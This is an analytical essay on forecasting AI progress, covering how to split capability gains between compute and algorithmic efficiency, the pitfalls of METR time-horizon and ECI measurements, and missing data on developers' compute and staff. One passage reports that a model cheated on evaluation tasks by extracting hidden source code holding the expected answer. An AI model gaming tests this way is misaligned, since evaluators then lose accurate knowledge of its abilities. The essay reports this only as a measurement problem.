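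More patenting still goes with about as much extra productivity growth as before, so the missing growth probably came from something other than patented ideas. That steady link doesn't fit well with the view that firms have become worse at turning ideas into growth, or with the suggestion in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* that ideas may have become harder to sell.

The result also depends on which firms one counts. Among publicly traded companies alone, patents per research dollar fell. Bloom and colleagues also used publicly traded companies for their company-level estimates, in which research productivity fell by about 9% a year. They measured ideas by growth in sales, employment, market value or revenue per worker, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to research. Clancy notes that a company that enters a larger market may sell more without any new ideas.

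The studies of single technologies partly answer this objection. A chip's transistor count doesn't depend on how well the company sells it, so poor sales can't explain why each doubling took more research. The objection is stronger against the company and national figures. Patent counts have their own weakness, since a firm can file more patents without having more good ideas. Fort and colleagues reduce this concern by showing similar increases when they adjust for patent quality.

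### A young field with fast-growing inputs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input in AI roughly triples each year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in about two years and eight months, an increase that took the chip industry 43 years.

When growth is this fast, the choice between measuring percentage gains and absolute gains matters much sooner. In the corn example, constant absolute gains lowered the growth rate by only half a percentage point over 28 years. Suppose an AI developer raises its algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 3 in one year, then adds 2 every year after that. Efficiency is multiplied by 3 in the first year, 1.67 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Few forecasters would call this steady progress, so constant absolute gains are a poor benchmark for algorithmic efficiency.

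Fast growth also weakens the case for assuming that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas (a λ of 1). Bloom and colleagues make this assumption partly because research effort usually grows gradually, but they accept that duplicated work and a shortage of talent could matter if a field tried to double its research in a single year. AI research input grows faster than that, so a forecaster should probably use a λ below 1. Otherwise, the forecaster will mistake losses from duplicated work for ideas getting harder to find.

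The objection about less able recruits applies only partly to AI. AI developers hire from a large pool of scientists and engineers and can offer high pay, so rapid hiring doesn't necessarily lower average ability and could raise it. Much of their research input is compute, which doesn't get worse as they buy more. If staff make up a third of research spending, halving their average ability reduces the combined research input by only about a fifth.

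Dividing spending by wages works badly for AI, however. If developers bid up the pay of the same few people, the calculated number of researchers rises although nobody has joined. If chips become cheaper, the same budget buys more experiments, but calculated effort stays the same. Counting staff and compute separately is safer.

The burden of knowledge is probably a smaller problem in AI for now. The trends that Benjamin Jones described built up over decades, and when a new AI method replaces an old one, some of the knowledge about the old one becomes unnecessary. For instance, a newcomer who works on Transformers doesn't need to master everything researchers once knew about LSTMs.

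Difficulty in turning ideas into economic growth doesn't affect algorithmic efficiency, but it matters to anyone who measures AI progress by revenue or GDP. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises the related possibility that, if a shortage of ideas isn't holding back the economy, large numbers of AI researchers would do less for growth than their numbers suggest.

A young field may also have a period of rising returns. In cancer research, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial, compared with just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find before they get harder. A constant β can't describe this rise and fall, so a forecaster who estimated β from the early years would wrongly expect good returns to continue.

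Early research is also easy to undercount, which makes research productivity appear to fall faster than it did. In 1971, Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the chip research that Bloom and colleagues counted. When they counted Intel alone, they found a 347-fold fall in research productivity instead of an 18-fold fall. Much early AI research took place in universities and at companies that are no longer in the lead, so a forecaster who tracks only today's leading developers could also undercount early research.

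## Can the choice of yardstick create or hide a slowdown?

The calculations so far rely on the measure of capability being accurate. Most forecasters use either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the trend in either can change slope for reasons unrelated to inputs or returns.

### How the two measures work

METR runs an AI agent six times on each of a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has also paid skilled people to do most of the tasks, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If p is that chance and t is the length,

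ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(H/t)

Here b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The two horizons can differ greatly. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) gives an 80% horizon of about one hour.

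The ECI needs no human times. Epoch AI takes scores from 41 benchmarks and works out how hard each benchmark is by looking at models that have taken several of them. A model gets a higher ECI if it does well on the harder ones. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits a logistic curve that links a model's ECI to its expected score p. In simplified form,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × (ECI − D)

where D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of the curve. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a model with 160 points is 7% better than one with 150.

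A constant pace means a constant doubling time on METR's measure and a constant number of points per year on the ECI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that one doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five ECI points among the models METR has tested. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Year | Horizon | Hours added that year | Doublings that year | ECI points added |
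|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 56 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 512 hours | 448 | 3 | 15 |

This record curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and so is the ECI. A plot in hours can also hide a slowdown. If the horizon doubles three times in the first year and twice in the second, it goes from 1 hour to 8 and then to 32. The yearly gain rises from 7 hours to 24, which looks like acceleration, although the number of doublings per year has dropped by a third.

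Growth accounting therefore has to use the logarithm of the horizon but the ECI as it is, because the ECI is already logarithmic. It also needs a scale elasticity for the measure being used. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tenfold compute adds 15 ECI points, which by Naam's rule would make the horizon eight times as long. With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45 for the time horizon, the same increase in compute makes it only 2.8 times as long. These estimates come from different models and periods, so they can differ without either being wrong. If the horizon grows eightfold in a year and training compute grows fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has grown 2.5-fold by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and about 25-fold by Whitfill and colleagues'.

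### The latest pace

Epoch AI puts progress on the ECI at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own internal version of the index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, the doubling times are about 4.3 and 3.7 months. The gap could come from the different periods or benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

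METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% time horizon of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Neither measure shows a slowdown up to that point.

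### What can distort the record

Most distortions change the capability record and leave the input record alone. The accounting then puts them down to productivity, whatever their real cause.

Saturation is the most familiar way a yardstick can create an apparent slowdown. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Suppose models gain 14 ECI points every year and a benchmark has a steepness of 0.1. If a model scores 50% now, its successors would score 80%, 94% and 98.5% over the next three years. The yearly gain shrinks from 30 percentage points to 14 and then to 4, although the pace on the ECI stays the same. If inputs were steady, anyone who used the raw score to measure capability would report a fall in γ, which is a productivity effect.

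The ECI avoids this problem as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks, but test designers can't avoid it entirely. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off they face in a test of, say, 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise only for models near that level. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models, but its results are noisy because few questions help measure any one model.

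METR has this problem with long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range covers about 15 months of progress, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. Noise like this can be mistaken for a rise or fall in productivity. The 80% horizon is less affected for now. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what the suite can measure at 50% success, but still well below it at 80%.

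The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days for largely the same models. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The revision raised the horizon's estimated yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Under the accounting formula, the whole difference would count as better algorithms, even though it involved no new training.

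The ECI also depends on its mix of benchmarks, because it combines different skills into one number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* found that most people score nearly perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse, so it uses four numbers instead. If developers moved their effort from mathematics to software, an index weighted towards mathematics would rise more slowly, which would look like lower returns even if returns had not fallen.

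How evaluators score cheating can change measured progress by more than a year's worth. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats such attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR trusts neither figure, and the gap between them is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at the recent pace. Productivity seems to leap if evaluators count cheating as success, and seems to fall if they count it as failure, since they may then mark down a model that could have solved the task honestly.

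A delay between training and release doesn't affect the pace of progress if it is the same for every model. But suppose a developer finishes a model every 12 months, each 15 points better than the last and trained on four times the compute, and then holds one back for an extra four months. The pace by release date drops from 15 points a year to about 11. If the forecaster also dates compute by release, its growth seems to fall from 4-fold to 2.8-fold a year, so part of the slowdown looks like an input effect. If the input data come from company accounts, which show inputs growing as before, the whole slowdown looks like a productivity effect.

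The choice of release date especially affects estimates over short periods. Todd estimated that Mythos represented six months of progress in two months, or in three if its full release took another month. That extra month would lower the estimated pace from triple the earlier rate to double.

Models that developers never release can have the same effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speed-up on Anthropic's own index was 1.7 times with earlier data and 1.9 times once METR included newer, unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), notes that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. If developers keep more of their best models to themselves, outsiders will see a slowdown. It will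 look like fewer inputs to those who count compute only for released models, and like lower returns to those who count total spending.

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce its answers, causes the opposite confusion by making a change in inputs look like a change in productivity. Models usually score higher if they can reason for longer, and Epoch AI lists separate ECI results for different reasoning settings of the same model. If every new model uses more compute per answer, scores rise without any more training compute, and the formula counts the gain as algorithmic progress. Once users won't pay for longer answers, compute per answer stops growing, and algorithmic progress seems to slow even though the real change is in an input.

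*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts something similar from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute budget. They can't do that once it takes a large share, so the post predicts that the time horizon will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A record of total training compute would not show this change in reinforcement learning's share.

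### Benchmarks against real work

The largest challenge to both measures comes from Naam's November 2026 article. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents complete real tasks inside the two companies. The 80% horizon for this work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

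Some of the gap in level is expected. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its task times are for people new to a project, who are slower than experienced staff. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already objected that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely require using a limited resource sparingly. A gap in level can also persist without a slowdown. If the gap at OpenAI stayed at 33-fold, AI performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about five doublings, or 20 months, but would improve just as fast.

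Naam's claim about growth is therefore the relevant one, but it has less evidence to support it. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show a growth rate. OpenAI's comparison covers four months, in which METR's trend predicts only one doubling.

OpenAI's data also look different at lower success rates. According to iXBT, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% by the time of the November report. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve, the length of task the agents complete 23% of the time has grown roughly fourfold. Assuming the figures run to October, METR's four-month doubling time would give 3.4-fold growth. Four percentages are too little data to establish whether progress slowed, but they don't suggest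 that it did.

The 80% horizon may be rising slowly because agents often fail at some kinds of work, however short the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If such work is a large enough share of the total, the overall success rate can't reach 80% even on short tasks until the agents improve at it. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models got better. If they now give them harder tasks, the success rates understate progress and make returns seem to fall when they haven't.

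On other real tasks, by contrast, agents did better than their measured horizons suggested. In early 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had made progress, though with imperfect results, on projects that would take people weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler. These projects had very clear specifications, which may explain why the agents did so well.

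METR's closest thing to a reply is its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which supports part of Naam's case. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so training may well raise benchmark scores faster than it improves work that needs judgment. If so, steady progress on benchmarks could hide a slowdown in other work.

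In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam against a critic who expects very capable AI soon because of the METR and ECI trends. Naam provides good evidence of how far agents are from working reliably, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they are closing that gap.

### Which measure for which split

The ECI is better than the time horizon for separating compute from algorithms, because it covers more skills and Epoch AI can extend it with harder benchmarks. The forecaster should compare models at similar inference compute and date them by the end of training where possible. The time horizon is easier to interpret, so it suits forecasts of what agents will be able to do. For accounting, the 80% time horizon is safer while long tasks are scarce, provided its elasticity is also estimated from 80% horizons.

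Success rates on real work are most useful for measuring inputs. They help show how much research labour AI agents supply, which a forecaster needs to know to judge whether research input has grown.

Neither index is well suited to the second step, separating research input from returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency is only a residual in both. A fixed goal is better if the work put into it is measured. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set performance level as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes between May 2024 and 2026, in 82 steps. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500.

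METR uses this figure to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. For six models it ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human figure also helps separate fewer inputs from lower returns, since a rise in the hours needed per 1% gain would be direct evidence of falling research productivity. But METR calls the estimate very uncertain. It rests on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses, and improvements that only help in large training runs won't show up in a small model.

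## What data on compute and researchers exist, and what is missing?

No developer publishes data on its compute and research labour in the form required for growth accounting. Outsiders assemble the figures from tax returns, share prospectuses, leaked investor documents and job sites, and forecasters have to do some guesswork to use each source.

### From dollars to operations

One of the few public series for a single developer's research compute covers OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had to file Form 990, the public tax return required of US nonprofits. Whitfill and colleagues built the series by combining these returns with spending data that Epoch AI had collected.

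The series includes the cost of experiments and training but not the cost of running models for users. Epoch AI's data separate these costs, but for 2018 and 2022 Whitfill and colleagues assume that serving users cost nothing. This assumption does not distort the 2018 figure. But in 2022 OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and it released ChatGPT that November. The 2022 figure for research compute is probably a little too high, which makes growth after 2022 look a little too slow.

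The next step is to convert dollars into operations:

FLOP = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

To convert between spending and compute, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and their utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they reached in practice. Denain and Wu, who convert in the other direction for two Chinese developers, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. With a chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, $1 billion then buys between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives an idea of the uncertainty.

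A forecaster who assumes 30% utilisation every year when the true figure is always 20% will overestimate the level of compute but get its growth rate right. The growth rate is wrong only when the error changes over time. This can happen when a developer shifts towards reinforcement learning, which has lower utilisation than ordinary training and so delivers fewer operations per dollar. If spending triples while average utilisation falls from 30% to 20%, compute only doubles. A forecaster who missed the shift would record a tripling of compute and wrongly attribute the shortfall in progress to lower returns.

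Tom's Hardware estimates that the $5.93 billion or more Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was about five times what it spent a year earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether its research compute also grew fivefold, because Anthropic doesn't disclose what share of its chips comes from each of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it pays more per unit for capacity it buys at short notice.

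The latest figures are often forecasts. The figure for OpenAI's 2024 spending comes from documents it showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI's $9 billion figure for 2025 is also a projection. If OpenAI had cut its research compute late in either year, these figures would not show it.

### How much compute goes to experiments?

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-known estimate. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

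To find out how much of this $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The cost would be $130 million if all three values were at the low end and $1.19 billion if all were at the high end, but both cases are unlikely.

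Final runs cost about $500 million in total. That leaves roughly $4.5 billion, or two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year, for experiments and other research. This remainder is only an upper limit on experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, based a very different assumption on the same press reports. To estimate research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they took the reported ratio of $1 billion for research to $3 billion for training and set each company's research compute at a third of the training compute of its known models. By Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, apparently because what OpenAI called "training" included far more than the final runs.

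Assuming a fixed ratio also makes estimated experiment compute grow exactly as fast as training compute. If a developer with 100 units of R&D compute increases the amount it uses for its final run from 10 units to 30, training compute triples and experiment compute falls from 90 units to 70. A forecaster who uses a fixed ratio would record a tripling of both. If algorithmic progress then slowed for lack of experiments, the forecaster would wrongly conclude that ideas had become much harder to find.

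Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this weakness and call research compute the coarsest of their variables. The weakness matters for their main question of how easily research labour can replace compute. Labour can replace compute very easily in one version of their model and hardly at all in the other. The second version depends on the number of large experiments a company can run, which the fixed ratio holds constant by assumption.

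Whitfill and colleagues avoid the ratio by using total R&D compute, which they suspect is more accurate than inferring experiments from training runs. This works well if training and experiments grow at similar rates. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute and grow threefold while experiments grow fourfold, effective compute should grow 12-fold in a steady state with r equal to 1. Using total compute for both gives about 15-fold. This error is tolerable in a long-run forecast, but it could easily hide a small slowdown.

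### Training compute

Training compute has the longest record, because Epoch AI estimates it model by model. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, a figure Whitfill and colleagues cite.

The measured growth rate of training compute depends on which models one counts. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) quotes a 2022 study which found that training compute doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, or grew fourfold a year. For the very large models that began to appear in late 2015, the study found that compute doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. A forecaster who switched from the first group of models to the second would find a sharp slowdown in compute growth even though none had occurred.

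No comparable public estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In May 2026 an Epoch AI researcher wrote that he didn't have a great estimate even of the total compute used by each of the five frontier developers with the most compute. OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which is enough to estimate roughly how many chips it had, but not how it used them.

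Figures for the whole industry are a poor substitute for figures on the leading developers. The same article concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers could keep increasing their compute quickly by taking a larger share, even if growth in world supply slows. Data centre ownership doesn't show who uses the compute either. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

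### Counting researchers

Epoch AI's figure of 1.6-fold growth a year for OpenAI covers all staff. Anthropic's headcount can be roughly estimated from its prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve. Adding the last quarter of 2025 brings twelve-month revenue to about $35 billion, which implies an average of about 5,300 employees. The same calculation gives roughly 2,000 for the year before. Anthropic's workforce would then have grown about two and a half times in a year, much faster than OpenAI's usual rate.

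Neither figure shows how many of these people do research. Whitfill and Wu had the same problem with their headcounts, which came from PitchBook, a business data company. They assumed that the ratio of research to other staff stayed constant, an assumption that was probably safer when the developers had few customers. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 1,600 while its researchers increase from 600 to 800, its total staff grows by 60% but its research staff by only 33%. A forecaster who used total staff would overstate the growth of research labour and find a fall in productivity that didn't happen.

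Pay could help correct for the quality of staff, but the data are poor. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements and salary websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. This method misses increases in total pay when developers compete for the same people by offering them shares, because salaries barely change.

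Douglas and Verstyuk avoid company data altogether. They count everyone whom the US census classifies as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist, and for compute they use the stock of computers in the whole US economy. Their model of research output Y is

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is computing capacity, L is the number of people and A here is the productivity of research rather than algorithmic efficiency. They took the exponents from outside AI. In the US scientific research industry in 2017, pay accounted for about 80% of value added, so they gave labour a weight of 0.8.

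Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing capacity (K) doubled about every two. Output grew more slowly than K because compute has a weight of only 0.2, so five doublings of K in ten years raise output by a factor of 2^(5 × 0.2), or 2. Growth in the number of researchers (L) raises output further. They conclude that cheaper computing was the main driver of AI progress over five decades, but that researchers matter more than most accounts allow.

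Such a broad count works only if AI's share of it stays the same. They accept that AI's share of compute probably changed. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing grew sixfold, as this might suggest, their model would attribute a 43% gain in output to productivity when it came from compute. The labour count has a similar problem, because growth in this occupation has slowed substantially since 2000, while the leading AI developers have hired ever faster.

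The labour weight of 0.8 also can't describe a frontier developer today. If Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on research compute and staff account for 80% of its research costs, its research payroll would be about $47 billion, which is more than its revenue over the last twelve months.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year and experiment compute grows fourfold, research input grows 1.9-fold with a labour weight of 0.8 and 2.9-fold with a weight of one third. If efficiency triples every year, the steady-state formula gives an r of about 1.7 with the first weight and 1.0 with the second.

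Counting only one developer's inputs can also mislead, because developers learn from each other. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the costly experimentation, for instance by training on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A forecaster who counted only MiniMax's own staff and chips would overstate how productive its research was. If the leaders then stopped the copying, MiniMax would slow down even if its own inputs stayed the same.

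For these reasons, the best unit of analysis is probably the leading developers as a group, with staff and compute measured for the same companies and years. A forecaster can then ignore most of the copying within the group.

### AI agents as research labour

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, though they call 2024 borderline. That assumption is not reasonable for 2026. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.

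The explanation for a change of pace depends on whether AI agents' work is counted as an input. Suppose a team of 100 researchers finds 100 improvements in its first year. In the second year, AI agents do the work of another 50 researchers. In the third year, the company uses some of the agents' chips to serve paying customers instead, and the agents do the work of only 20.

| Year | Human researchers | Agents' work, in researchers | Improvements found | Improvements per human | Improvements per unit of labour |
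|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Counting the agents as well as the people shows that productivity was constant and that the loss of chips caused the slowdown. If only people are counted, inputs look constant, and productivity appears to rise by half in the second year and fall by a fifth in the third. That fall could be mistaken for ideas getting harder to find.

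It is therefore more useful to count agents' work as research labour, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and to record it separately from human work. A change in returns then means a change in how much progress a given amount of work and experiment compute yields, whether people or agents do the work. Under this convention, research input rises when a developer improves its agents, even without buying anything, because the same chips do more research. Forecasters who want to know whether money could restore an earlier pace should therefore also report the number of people and chips.

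The agents' work is hard to measure. The forecaster can't infer it from the number of improvements, because productivity would then be constant by definition. The volume of code is also a poor measure. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean each engineer did the research of 45 people.

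A better measure is the time skilled people would have needed to do the agents' work that staff accepted, minus the time staff spent instructing and checking the agents. In the second year of the example, the agents might have completed 60 researcher-years of work while staff spent 10 researcher-years supervising them, a net gain of 50. This figure is probably still too high, because staff may give agents many small jobs they would never have done themselves, and an hour saved on such a job is worth less than an hour of a researcher's time.

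Adding agents to people also assumes that one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + (A × K)/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI researchers, c is the compute that one of them needs, and A is algorithmic efficiency. With 1,000 people and enough compute for 4,000 AI researchers, L is 5,000. They intend the formula for a future AI that can do everything a human researcher does.

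Current AI agents can do only part of the work of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, where doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Better AI does more work per unit of compute and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose agents finish 80% of a project's tasks instantly, and people take as long as before on the remaining 20%. The team can then complete five times as many projects, however many agents it runs. Beyond that point, counting additional agent-hours as labour would make returns appear to fall, when the real constraint is a shortage of people.

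Forecasters must also avoid counting the same chips twice. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment compute and the inference compute behind research agents as separate inputs. If the labour count already includes agents' work, the chips that run them shouldn't also count as experiment compute. Outsiders can't separate the two for Anthropic, because the $5.93 billion estimate includes internal use of Claude. An unknown part of the estimate's fivefold growth is therefore growth in research labour.

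### What developers have to disclose

The most useful legal disclosure requirement comes from securities law, which requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US regulator on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Accounting rules are designed for investors, though, and a company can meet them without reporting experiments separately from final training runs. Denain and Wu had the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai but still had to estimate the final runs.

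The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and to show it to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. There is no similar requirement for the number of researchers.

Company commitments add little public data. Anthropic needs records of its inputs to apply its own safety threshold, but outsiders have seen only METR's redacted account.

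Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that developers could track. Several would fill the gaps in the data, including the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute and how much of its R&D spending goes to capital rather than staff. They consider these three relatively straightforward for companies to collect, while records of how researchers spend their time would take more work. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures, such as the division of compute, confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Both the tracking and the reporting are voluntary. Industry totals would suit growth accounting quite well, provided the governments published them often enough and kept the same companies in the sample.

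### The minimum dataset

To work out how much of a change in pace came from inputs and how much from returns per unit of input, a forecaster needs the following series for the same group of developers, preferably every quarter, from well before the change until after it. The last row covers improvements that work better in larger training runs, whose effects are misattributed under the simple accounting formula.

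| Series | Status | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | Public for Anthropic, estimated for OpenAI | Prospectuses, press reports |
| R&D compute spending | Public for MiniMax and Z.ai, estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic | Prospectuses, press reports |
| Chip types, prices and utilisation | Estimated | Rental prices and assumed ranges |
| Training compute of each model | Estimated for many models, held only by developers for leading closed models of 2026 | Epoch AI's database |
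| Experiment compute | Held only by developers | An upper limit, from subtracting final runs from R&D spending |
| Compute that runs research agents | Held only by developers | Nothing separate from other internal use |
| Total staff | Estimated | Business databases, revenue per employee |
| Research staff and their experience | Held only by developers | Assumed share of total staff |
| Research payroll | Held only by developers | Total staff costs for DeepMind and early OpenAI, salary websites |
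| Agents' accepted work and the time staff spend supervising it | Held only by developers | Shares of code written by AI |
| Old and new training methods compared at several scales | Mostly held only by developers | A few published experiments |

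## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress fall between 2-fold and 10-fold a year, though one is as high as 60-fold. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, it accounts for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute with 2-fold algorithmic progress, and about a quarter with 60-fold.

The estimates differ so much because algorithmic progress is a residual, the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain. The simplest way to estimate it is to pick a level of performance and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows how much the result depends on the level chosen. For models that identify objects in photographs, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a 2.9-fold improvement a year.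 For 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. Only the best recent models came near 88%, so that figure probably rests on a few models released close together. The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for text. It collected results for over 400 language models, of which about 231 had enough information to use. Each result is a model's loss when predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles or in Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow.

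They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N (the adjustable values in a model) and the amount of training text D. They then let both become more effective over time t, in years:

L = a/(N × e^(nt))^p + b/(D × e^(dt))^q

Here n and d are the yearly rates at which better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d.

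Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year. They tried about 90 versions and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a similar median but a wider interval.

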